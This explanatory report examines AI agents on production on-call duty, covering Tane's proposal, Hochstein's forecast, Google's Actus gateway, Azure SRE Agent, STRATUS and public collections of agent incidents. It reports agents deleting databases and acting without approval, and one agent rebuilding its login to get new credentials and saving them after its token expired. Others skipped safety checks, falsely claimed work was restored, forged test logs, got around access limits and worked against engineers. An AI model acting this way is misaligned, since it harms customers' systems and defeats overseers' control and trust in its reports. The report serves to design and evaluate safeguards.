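Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should take every page and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". He has a commercial interest because he is building a product for this, called polylane, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

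He starts by arguing that companies designed on-call work around a shortage of human attention. To avoid waking engineers too often, teams set their alerts to ignore small problems. Dashboards compress millions of measurements into a view a person can grasp at a glance, and rotations divide the burden among engineers. Many pages only require someone, not a particular engineer, to look at the telemetry and decide that nothing is seriously wrong, and until recently only a person could do that.

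Agents now write much of the code, so production changes faster, but people still investigate failures. Tane thinks this limits how fast a company can release software. If agents investigate instead, each check costs almost nothing and the team can run thousands. Agents could look into an error rate that is acceptable but different from usual, or slow requests that have become 3% slower. Teams ignore such signals today, and some later become outages.

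In Tane's design, an agent closes false alarms and records its reasons. For a real problem, it tests several explanations in parallel, with access to everything a senior engineer would consult, including the code, the release history and how the services depend on each other. It then repairs the fault automatically or writes a code change, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. If it can do neither, it pages an engineer with its findings. The same agent also examines each proposed code change before release. For example, it might use live traffic to check whether a database change would block a table that customers are using.

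Tane expects most teams to refuse because they don't trust agents, just as they distrusted coding agents a year earlier. He suggests starting with the noisiest alert. An agent with read-only access would post its assessment before any engineer looks, and after two weeks the team would count how often an engineer reached a conclusion the agent hadn't.

Much of this is already happening. Resolve AI sells an agent that responds to pages before an engineer does, and an Amazon team uses one to investigate alarms about Kiro. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, the agent had narrowed the cause to either a software bug or a change in capacity and recommended a next step. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. This supports Tane on investigation, but the on-call engineer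 was still awake to read the findings and decide what to do.

His preferred output, a code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, has the same drawback. If the fault is urgent, somebody has to get up and review the change, or else customers wait until morning or the agent acts without approval. Some repairs also aren't code changes. For example, AWS's engineers restored EC2 with restarts and a limit on incoming work.

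The two-week trial would also make the agent look better than it is. The alert that everyone ignores is probably one of the easiest to assess, and engineers who read the agent's assessment first are more likely to agree with it. The comparison would be fairer if the engineers wrote down their own conclusions before seeing the agent's.

TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that the average repair time at Krafton, a video-game company, fell from 53.5 minutes in 2024 to 10.3 in 2026. Junghun Kim, an engineer there, credits the company's response process, "not some sort of AI magic". Krafton uses agents only to assist, because they still make wrong judgements and some actions are hard to undo.

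### Hochstein's forecast

The day after Tane's post, Lorin Hochstein replied on his blog, Surfing Complexity, that the danger is in the incidents agents can't handle (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). He regards an on-call agent as a control system, like an aircraft's autopilot. A controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, and agents are complex enough to make Tane's plan possible, but complexity also makes a controller harder for people to understand. He argues that unexpected behaviour by such controllers contributes to the worst failures, citing the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples.

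He doesn't expect better models to solve this, since greater ability doesn't make an agent behave more like a person. His example is the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goal by means no reasonable colleague would use.

Hochstein agrees that agents will repair many incidents successfully. To do so, they will need permission to act without human approval. Eventually they will try to repair an incident that is too complex for them and make it worse. People will step in only after several failed attempts, and will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

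That could happen at the shop, which has ten checkout servers with 20 database connections each and a database that can handle about 200 connections. Suppose a badly written query slows the database one night. The agent detects slow checkouts and adds ten servers, which raises the number of connections to 400 and slows the database further. It then adds 20 more servers, bringing the total to 800 connections. At 02:45 it pages an engineer, who removes the extra servers. The agent detects failing checkouts and too few servers, so it adds the servers back.

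The engineer now has to notice that the agent is undoing the repair, stop it, and find one slow query in telemetry that mostly shows the overload the agent created. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, adds that this engineer will be out of practice. Kalache isn't opposed to automated repair, having designed a self-repairing system at LinkedIn in 2012.

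Two rules would have helped the shop, and neither requires the agent to recognise that it can't handle an incident. The agent should page someone as soon as its first repair fails, which here would have been about 20 minutes earlier. When the engineer takes over, the agent should lose its write access and give them a list of every change it made.

### Does an agent know when an incident is beyond it?

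Tane's plan does require this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied it as a choice between two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, W the cost of a wrong action and L the cost of calling a person. The agent should act only if

(1 − p) × W < L, which means p > 1 − L/W

If a wrong repair does 20 times as much harm as waking an engineer, the agent should act only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If it is right 78% of the time but estimates its chance of being right at 97%, it will act, and its mistakes will do on average 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 times as much harm as waking an engineer.

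The researchers tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they acted. GPT-5-mini tended to act once it was told its information was about 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano needed 91%. Changing an agent's model could therefore change how often the agent calls its team, even if no settings change.

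GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was given more time to reason and told the consequences of a mistake. Another model made almost perfect choices after special training when the prompt stated how accurate its information was, but was right only about 84% of the time without that figure. These were small or older models, and none of the tasks involved incidents. Still, an on-call team can estimate an agent's accuracy only for failures it has seen before, and Tane wants the agent to call a person for the others.

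An incident can also look familiar to an agent that can't handle it. When Palcuie showed Claude the graph of the lost cache, Claude interpreted it as an ordinary rush of customers, so a rule to escalate novel problems wouldn't have made it call anyone. Similarly, when AWS's engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to analyse the DynamoDB logs after the outage, it singled out a failure at 11:49 PM, but the address record had been empty since 11:48. Howard says Amazon Q had found an effect, not the cause, though it did help the engineers narrow the search.

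Incidents with several faults are especially likely to mislead an agent. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live test systems. Depending on the agent and model, the agents correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the problems and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. When there was more than one fault, they tended to reach only part of the answer, and an agent that has found one real fault has little reason to think it needs help with another.

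Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, came closer to a bad night on call. Over an hour they introduced about sixty faults into a running application, with around six active at a time. Every two minutes the agent could read the alerts and act. For each fault it could earn a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for then finding the cause and a third for then repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never finished a repair in time. (An agent that grouped every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3.)

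The conditions were deliberately harsh. The researchers removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes, and one of the two models they used, Kimi K2.5, was no longer among the strongest. The score also gives no credit for calling a person, so it measures how often the agents needed help but not whether they would have asked for it.

### Has Hochstein's incident happened yet?

His forecast has four parts: an agent tries to repair a failure, it makes the failure worse, people get involved late, and they have to work against the agent. None of the AI cases in this report has all four.

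| Case | Repairing a failure? | Made it worse? | People came in late? | People had to fight it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro at AWS | Probably | Yes, if the Financial Times' sources are right | Unknown | Not reported |
| PocketOS | Only a login problem in a test system | Yes | Yes, after the deletion | No |
| DataTalks.Club | No, removing duplicate servers | Yes | No, the owner was watching | No |
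| AWS failover (no AI) | It responded to apparent failures | Yes | No, engineers were already at work | Yes, they switched it off |

The closest parallel involving an AI agent is the AWS outage linked to Kiro. *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* (Landymore) quotes an AWS employee who called that outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable". But nobody has described engineers struggling with the agent.

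The PocketOS incident is the clearest example of an agent failing to ask for help when it should have. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the agent confessed it had chosen to fix the login problem without asking.

Stories about unnamed companies can't settle the question, because without a company name, a date or a log, nobody can rule out that an engineer caused the outage or that it never happened. The lack of a confirmed case isn't strong evidence against Hochstein's view either, since AWS's on-call agent, for example, could not change resources until late August 2026, the week he and Tane published their posts.

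A team that checks the agent's diagnoses by breaking a test copy of its system can also count how many changes the agent makes before it calls anyone. The tests should include some faults that the agent's tools can't repair, and some that resemble familiar ones, like the lost cache, because those are the faults the agent is least likely to recognise it can't fix.

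## Google's AI Operator: limits enforced outside the model

A team can't count on an agent to notice that an incident is beyond it, so the limits on its actions have to be enforced outside the agent. Google does this with a separate gateway program, Actus. Google's on-call agent, AI Operator, investigates an alert and chooses a repair, but it has no direct access to the tools that change production. It sends each proposed repair to Actus, which checks it before anything is changed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this design in a white paper that Google published on May 28, 2026, according to *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*.

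AI Operator is a dedicated on-call agent, so its lessons apply directly to products sold as AI SREs. But the account comes from Google, which built the agent, and it describes how the safeguards are supposed to work in much more detail than their performance in practice.

### One proposal on its way to production

Suppose a service runs in three cells (groups of servers), each able to handle 1,000 requests a second. At 3 a.m. customers send 1,500 requests a second, so each cell handles 500. Cell B starts returning errors, and AI Operator decides to drain it, which means telling the load balancer to stop sending it requests.

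Actus offers the agent a restricted list of tools, filtered for the situation, and turns the agent's choice into an exact plan that specifies the service and the cell. The agent can't write its own mitigation script. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) lists draining, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity among Google's standard kinds of mitigation. An agent that tried to delete and recreate an environment, as Kiro reportedly did, would presumably find no tool for it.

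Actus then does a dry run. Google requires every system that agents use to support one, so that the agent, the gateway and any human reviewer can check the effect beforehand. Here the dry run would show the load on cells A and C rising from 500 to 750 requests a second, which they can handle.

The next check requires an open incident. This stops an agent from making cleanup changes to production when nothing is wrong, but it doesn't show that the action suits the incident. An outsider who can trigger an alert by sending failing requests can also cause the incident that the check requires.

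Actus also checks for other changes in progress, because two actions that are safe alone can be dangerous together. If an engineer is already draining cell A, draining cell B as well would leave one cell with all the traffic. Another example, from Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, is a rollback, which is usually safe but not while the service is receiving new settings.

Finally, Google's system calculates a risk score from current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed over a period. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the formula or the threshold. If the score is too high for the agent to act alone, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer. The table applies these checks to the same proposal at three times of day, with invented numbers.

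| | 3 a.m. | 6 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 1,500 | 1,920 | 2,700 |
| Load on A and C after the drain (limit 1,000 each) | 750 | 960 | 1,350 |
| Open incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting change? | No | No | No |
| Result | Actus drains B | Actus asks an engineer | Actus refuses |

At 8 p.m. the drain would overload the two healthy cells, even if an engineer approved it. Google wants its tools to be unable to take down production by themselves, whoever calls them, so the gateway checks spare capacity for both people and agents. This protects the service when a tired engineer approves a drain too quickly.

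In the 6 p.m. case, if traffic is growing and the engineer takes ten minutes to approve, A and C may no longer have room. Actus therefore needs to repeat the capacity check when it drains the cell, for the same reason that Amazon's Enactor should have rechecked the age of its plan. The white paper doesn't specify whether Actus does this.

After the drain, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure until it can determine whether the action succeeded. AI Operator separately waits and rechecks the alert. A team needs both checks because traffic can leave cell B as planned while the errors continue elsewhere.

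Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call Actus an agent too, but they describe its safety limits as deterministic, meaning the same request under the same conditions gets the same answer. Unlike the safety rules in PocketOS's prompt, which could only influence the model, a check in the gateway can stop the command.

The checks do little to catch a wrong diagnosis. If AI Operator mistook a lost cache for a surge in customer traffic, its proposal to add servers would probably pass every check, because the tool is on the allowed list, the dry run would show nothing alarming, and an incident would be open. Actus would limit the damage, but customers would still be waiting for the right repair.

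### Separate identities and access on demand

Google forbids agents from using their developers' permanent credentials. Papapanagiotou and colleagues worry that a single bad prompt could otherwise bring down Google's services worldwide. Each agent gets its own identity, which lets Google reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the agent that made it.

The agent also receives access only when it needs it. In the example, the permission might cover draining cell B for this one service and expire after a few minutes. If the agent read a planted instruction in a log half an hour later, it would no longer have write access.

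Access on demand works only if the agent can't get access some other way. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Microsoft learned this with Azure SRE Agent. In an early test, the agent's short-lived token for GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens in its files for later.

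Microsoft has since moved the agent's commands into a small virtual machine, separate from the program that does the reasoning and issues credentials. A command that needs a credential gets a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine replaces the placeholder with a real credential as the request leaves, but only for one call to one approved destination. The machine also blocks outgoing connections by default. An agent here could still read a token left in a project file, as PocketOS's agent did, but it could send the token only to destinations the proxy allows.

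### Ten actions or one

Google also requires limits on how fast an agent can act. Suppose that a person needs five minutes to react to a bad change, and that the agent acts every 30 seconds:

300 seconds ÷ 30 seconds = 10 actions

If the gateway allows one action every ten minutes, the agent can take at most one in five minutes. The engineer will probably need longer than that to intervene, because Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give five minutes as Google's usual target just for acknowledging a page. If the engineer needs another ten minutes to understand the problem, an unlimited agent can take 30 actions in those 15 minutes, while the limited one can take two.

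To enforce the limit, the gateway should measure the time since the last action, because a counter that resets at fixed times such as 2:10 and 2:20 would let the agent act at 2:09 and again at 2:11. The gateway should also count the actions of all agents together. Ten agents with separate limits could take ten actions at once, which is why Google's gateway enforces global limits.

A rate limit doesn't help when the first action causes the disaster, as it did with PocketOS's agent, which made only one request. The gateway therefore also has to limit the size of each action, for example by rejecting any request to drain more than one cell.

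Google requires circuit breakers to prevent runaway loops. A circuit breaker stops all further actions once the agent reaches a limit, such as two failed repairs in a row. In the earlier example of the slow database, where the agent kept adding checkout servers, a breaker set to trip after one failed repair would have stopped the agent at ten extra servers instead of thirty.

Engineers can also stop agents manually with what Google calls the "Red Button". It lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across the whole company. Withdrawing L3 permission is the mildest option, since agents can still investigate and propose repairs while people decide. An engineer can therefore use it before knowing which agent is causing trouble.

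The button pauses an action without reversing it, and stopping halfway can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving traffic between regions, a pause might leave customers connected to servers that are about to shut down. Google requires that operators be able to interrupt any agent action, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain what happens to half-finished ones. The button also has to work when many other systems are broken. Amazon's recovery tools for DynamoDB depended on the component that had failed, so a team should test its own stop button during a simulated outage.

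### How AI Operator earns more autonomy

New agents at Google start at L2, where a person approves every action. An agent moves to L3 only for certain well-defined situations, and only after a long record of matching what human experts did in past incidents. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. For the final mitigation, the agent must match the expert answer exactly, including the program and version to roll back, so "roll back the release" without a version fails.

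This is stricter than comparing approval rates, but the expert answers may contain errors. To save engineers work, Google's software suggests a description of the mitigation when an incident ends, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. An engineer who has just finished a long incident may accept a slightly wrong suggestion, for the same reasons people approve an agent's proposals without reading them. The agent's score would then depend partly on mistakes made by the software that suggests the descriptions.

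A convincing record also needs many incidents. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong in no more than 1% of cases of one kind, a team needs 299 correct answers in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05 (the same calculation as for the 160 clean attempts in *LogJack*). Google may collect that many quickly, but a company with 20 such incidents a year would need about 15 years. A small company therefore can't rely on a track record to show that an agent is safe, and depends more heavily on limiting the damage the agent can do.

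### What Google has measured

Google's clearest evidence is a controlled comparison in which AI-written hypotheses cut average time to mitigation by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions on one screen, with a larger cut of roughly 44% for supported incidents.

The white paper doesn't describe how Google arrived at the 44%. Product teams have built more than a hundred automatic checks for these dashboards, possibly for the failures they understood best, which would make the supported incidents easier than average. The two percentages also can't be added, because an engineer may use both a hypothesis and a dashboard in the same incident.

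Both figures are for hypotheses and dashboards, which help a person who still decides what to do, and neither measures AI Operator. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but it acts alone only in minor ones. Google hasn't published how often its repairs worked, and the paper doesn't report how often its actions caused harm. The paper does show one incident in which the agent got the cause wrong and failed to fix the problem. A second model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report.

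Without that rate, and the same rate for Google's engineers on similar incidents, nobody outside Google can tell whether the agent does less harm than people would. The paper is good evidence that a large company can build these safeguards, but readers can learn little from it about how much harm the safeguards prevent.

### Azure SRE Agent's approval modes

Google starts from a short list of permitted tools, whereas Microsoft starts by allowing almost everything because its customers use Azure in so many different ways. Microsoft's agent can run any action that an engineer can run with Azure's command-line program, provided the agent's permissions allow it. The main exceptions are deletions and commands that touch Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. The agent also won't change a resource that an administrator has locked as read-only.

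Blocking deletions would rule out the worst outcomes at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but an agent can do a lot of harm without deleting anything. Mehta describes one that was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent's memory contained a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, so it skipped the last two checks and shut the machine down. Microsoft's approval policy didn't cover the route the agent used.

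Microsoft's published statements about approval are hard to reconcile. Its *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* stated in October 2025 that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit approval. Mehta wrote in August 2026 that every change requires approval. But Microsoft sets new incident response plans to Autonomous mode by default.

Permissions probably explain most of the difference. A new agent has only read access and must ask a person before making any change, even in Autonomous mode. The October statement is therefore right until a customer grants write access without changing that default. Mehta may be describing Microsoft's own deployment rather than the settings customers get.

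Review mode can also fail if nobody is awake to approve a repair. In Microsoft's example, an alert about high memory arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges the page, investigates "while you sleep", proposes a restart and waits for someone to press Approve. Acknowledging a page normally stops the paging system from trying the next person. Unless the team has arranged a separate call for approvals, the agent may have stopped the pages that would have woken the only person who could approve the restart.

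Mehta thinks asking a person about every change leaves that person "operating the system one click at a time". Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each proposal on the operation, the target and the quality of the evidence. Scoring the evidence goes beyond the checks Google describes for Actus, and it would have helped with the virtual machine because two of the five checks were missing. Mehta calls the guard the least settled part of the design.

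### STRATUS: undo the repair and try another

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system designed on the assumption that an agent's first repair will often be wrong. It records the current state of the system being repaired, runs up to 20 commands and then measures whether that system is worse off. If it is, a separate part of STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order, and the agent tries a different repair from the original state.

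To compare the states, STRATUS calculates a severity:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters. In the slow database example, with all three weights set to 1, there are three alerts and one broken promise before the repair (checkout takes longer than the shop guarantees), so the severity is 4. The agent then adds ten servers, which overload the database. This raises the count to six alerts and two broken promises, so the severity is 8. STRATUS would remove the ten servers and try something else, while the agent in the earlier example added twenty more.

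The researchers tested three versions with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems repaired |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Make only one attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

Thirteen problems is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference is large. A second attempt helped very little when the changes from the agent's first attempt were still in place. Engineers who take over from an agent mid-incident face the same problem, which is a good reason to have the agent undo its failed repairs before handing over.

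STRATUS also repaired 9 of 18 problems (50.0%) in ITBench, another set of tests, where the reference agent repaired 9.2%. But in eight of the problems, the test had introduced the fault in a way that let STRATUS remove it by restarting the failing program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a restart might not fix a real fault, such as a wrong setting, which would remain afterward.

They also prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value, provided that every undo is perfect and only one agent makes changes at a time. The severity can still rise during a repair. In one of their examples, a faulty software version raises it from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and customers would experience the higher severity in the meantime.

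The severity formula also misses harm that triggers no alerts. STRATUS keeps a repair if the severity stays the same, so it could keep one that installs an attacker's software without breaking anything. It limits this risk by rejecting actions it can't reverse and by replacing some destructive actions with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues concede that actions can't always be undone perfectly, particularly when they have effects outside the system.

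The lock that admits one agent at a time may not block engineers or deployment programs. If an engineer corrects a setting while STRATUS is testing a repair to the same component, undoing that repair could restore the old, wrong setting.

Yang and colleagues criticise STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. Its mitigation agent both plans the repair and runs the commands, although other software restricts which commands it can run. In Google's design, Actus would sit between those two steps. The approaches complement each other because a gateway can block a bad action before it runs, and an undo can reverse one that the gateway let through.

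### Malik's network operations system

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs network equipment at a large cloud provider. Malik works on Microsoft's Azure network. Before each change, the system works out which customers would be affected if the change failed and whether other equipment could take over. It saves the device's settings, makes the change and watches the device for a set period. If the device's health gets worse, the system restores the saved settings without waiting for a person.

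The system can also reduce autonomy automatically. If an agent fails too often at one category of incident, a circuit breaker lowers its autonomy level for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. Engineers' decisions to overrule the agent also count against it. In an emergency, an engineer withdraws the agents' autonomy with the red button.

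Separate breakers for each category suit the kind of error Palcuie found, in which an agent misreads the same failure every time. But they work only if the system records the failure under the right category. If the agent adds servers and the caches then refill by themselves, the system will count another success at handling high demand, even though the problem was empty caches.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories and cuts repair times from hours to minutes. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those repairs affected customers. He also reports "zero critical incidents". These claims are self-reported, and the paper doesn't give the number of repairs, the exact period or a definition of a critical incident.

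A count of zero critical incidents means little without the number of repairs. By the same reasoning as in the example with 299 answers, if the system made 100 independent repairs without a critical incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with about 0.03% after 10,000 repairs. The paper is more useful for the design it describes, especially the automatic demotion, than as evidence of safety.

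### What the limits cost

Safeguards take time while customers are waiting. A dry run or a capacity check may take seconds, so it is nearly always worth doing, but waiting for a person can take many minutes. Let p be the chance that a proposed repair is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, D the extra disruption it would cause and d the delay from asking. If the reviewer never rejects a good repair, asking reduces total disruption only if

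p × c × D > d

If a harmful repair adds 300 minutes of disruption, a reviewer catches half of the harmful repairs, and asking for approval takes five minutes, then approval is worth the delay only when more than one proposal in 30 is harmful. Restarting a single server is probably harmful far less often than that, and a mistake would add less disruption. An action that could destroy data would cause so much disruption that approval is worth the delay even when mistakes are very rare. This supports Google's practice of requiring approval for some actions and not others, though Google hasn't published the rate of harmful actions needed for the calculation.

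STRATUS's safety measures also slow it down. It took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem in AIOpsLab, while the benchmark's own agent took under four and repaired 46.2% of the problems. In a real outage, some of the extra ten minutes would go to repairs that temporarily made things worse.

Engineers also need a way around the limits when the gateway breaks or refuses a repair they know is right, but any such route is a weak point. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an administrator of Azure SRE Agent can write a hook (a small program that checks the agent's tool calls) that permits an action despite an agent-wide ban. Azure logs every override, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't prevent mistakes. Mehta also reports that Microsoft recently closed a gap that let an agent perform a blocked action with a different tool.

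Therefore, only people should have emergency access. A company can store the credential where no agent can read it, set it to expire after an hour, and alert a colleague whenever someone uses it. If engineers use it every week, the normal limits are probably too tight, and emergency access has become the usual way to change production.

The gateway is another complicated program that can fail, so Hochstein's argument about complexity applies to it too. If Actus stops responding and blocks everything, agents can't repair anything and people need another way to make repairs. If it lets everything through, the agents lose their limits when something is already wrong. Google's design principles partly address this. In *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, Malesevic and Heiser write that Google sees no need to replace ordinary automation that already works, and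 that it requires a backup for every agent and a plan for when the AI fails.

Small firms can't copy all of this, because Google can test its agents on a steady supply of incidents and require its internal systems to support dry runs. Running an agent is fairly cheap. Model usage for STRATUS cost about $0.88 per problem in AIOpsLab and $6.11 in ITBench. Azure's charges are harder to predict because Microsoft charges separately for continuous monitoring and active work. *3 Ways to Get More from Azure SRE Agent* (dchelupati, 2026) advises customers to start with a narrow set of tasks because every investigation uses paid tokens. The larger expense is the engineering time to build and maintain the limits.

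A small shop can still get much of the protection from a short program between the agent and production. It might accept only three requests: restart checkout, return to the previous release, or add up to two servers. The program would hold the write credential, refuse a second action within ten minutes, and stop completely when an engineer changes one setting. It would have no risk score and would sometimes refuse a needed repair, in which case it would have to page an engineer. But an agent that could change production only through this program couldn't delete the customer database, whatever it concluded from the logs.

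## How often agents damage production: what the incident collections show

Google hasn't published how many of AI Operator's actions did harm. Public collections of AI incidents, by contrast, describe hundreds of harmful actions, but nobody knows how many harmless ones agents took over the same period. The collections therefore can't show how often agents fail. They do show how agents fail, and they cover far more cases than the few that companies and the press have described in detail. Most of their software cases involve coding agents.

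### The 547 failures on GitHub

The most detailed collection comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. The researchers gathered 16,586 GitHub issues (public bug reports and feature requests) from the projects of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. They were looking for safety failures, which they define as unintended harm during ordinary use, excluding deliberate attacks. Three language models voted on which issues described such a failure, which left 789. The lead author and two other annotators then read those and kept 547, discarding set-up errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs that had done no operational harm.

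Each issue could get several of 33 labels. These are nine of the categories that matter most for production systems:

| What the agent did | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed code, data or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
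| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Leaked passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |
| Broke the computer or build system it was working on | 24 | 4.4% |

The rows add up to 801 because an incident can have more than one label. Al Hasan and Biswas overlook this once, when they add up the counts for the three kinds of misleading report and give the total as 189 incidents. The true number could be anywhere from 86 to 189. They call two of these categories "deception" and "fabrication", but explain that the words describe the agent's output and imply nothing about its intent.

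The annotators agreed closely when they labelled test batches of 30 and 39 issues. This shows that they applied the definitions in the same way, but not that the users' reports were true. The labels also don't separate live systems from files on a developer's own computer, so the 547 aren't all cases of damage to production.

### What the severe failures had in common

The annotators graded 176 issues as high severity and 150 as critical, together nearly 60% of the total. Critical failures cause immediate, irreversible harm. Their examples include the deletion of more than 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 wasted on an oversized cloud database, though that sum would be minor for a large company.

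According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the severe cases often combined an unauthorised change, a misleading claim of completion and a failure to stop. One developer reported all three after asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding code, without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, and the service wouldn't start. It then claimed to have restored the file, though its changes were still there. It also added a library that didn't work on that host, which crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback. An on-call agent that behaved like this would cause a second fault while misleading its team about the first.

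Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the two tasks closest to incident repair. During bug fixing alone, the researchers recorded 155 unauthorised modifications, 76 unsupported claims and 60 pieces of forged evidence. They conclude that agents "rarely fail safely" and tend to change things when they should halt. But the dataset can't show how rare safe failures are, because users have no safety failure to report when an agent gets stuck, stops and asks for help.

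The researchers also write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's freedom to change its environment. This is plausible, since an agent can't delete data without write access, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical, compared with somewhat under half of the failures in optimisation and documentation. The gap is moderate, and developers may use agents more for fixing bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas warn in their limitations section against reading the task figures as comparative risks.

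Their findings about causes need similar caution. They attribute 244 issues to agents giving an instruction too little priority, but public issues rarely include the logs that could confirm this. Some of their evidence is the agent's own explanation after the event, which is as weak as the PocketOS "confession".

### Cyera's cases without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a wider search by the security company Cyera, whose research team collected 7,246 reports, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press, GitHub and online forums. The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

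Cyera sells products that companies would buy to prevent such damage, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its numbers also don't fit together. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which makes 218, neither 188 nor 344. The largest category, real-world damage, does add up:

65 deletions + 30 disruptions + 23 silent data errors + 19 financial losses = 137

Some of the examples have little to do with company systems. They include stranded robotaxis, a user's cryptocurrency wallet and the contents of someone's Windows drive. Others may be the same event told more than once. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate runaway agents that each ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. These seem more likely to be one story that changed as people retold it than three different events.

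### The AI Incident Database and other collections

The AI Incident Database, a public research project, covers every kind of harm from AI. It held 1,505 incidents in June 2026 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*). Few of them involve production systems. Deepfakes were the largest group among the 346 incidents added for 2025, according to TechRound. The database relies on public media reports, so it probably misses many incidents (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*).

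The AI Incident Database is especially useful because it groups reports by event. It lists the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage as one incident each, with five reports apiece. But those reports aren't all independent first-hand accounts. The database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), one of the Kiro reports, reproduces a personal blog post that seems to retell the press coverage.

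Two narrower collections have stricter standards of evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) began with 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and ended with 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Most are attacks or security flaws, but 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 reports of coding agents misusing files and classed 158 as confirmed incidents.

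| Collection | Main sources | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | GitHub issues | Harm from coding tools in ordinary use | 547 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Databases, press, GitHub, forums | Harm to organisations from AI, without an attacker | 188 |
| AI Incident Database | Press | Harm from any AI system | 1,505 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of source | Agent failures, attacks and security flaws | 487, with 92 not involving an attacker |
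| Zhong and colleagues | Mostly GitHub issues | Misuse of files by coding agents | 290, with 158 confirmed |

The counts depend heavily on the inclusion rules. Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025, while Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed hundreds of failures, mostly from the second half of that year. According to Channel Dive, StackGen, which sells an operations platform, examined almost 180,000 public records and counted at least nine cases since the previous year in which agents wiped data or live systems. Cyera counts 65 deletions, though over a longer period.

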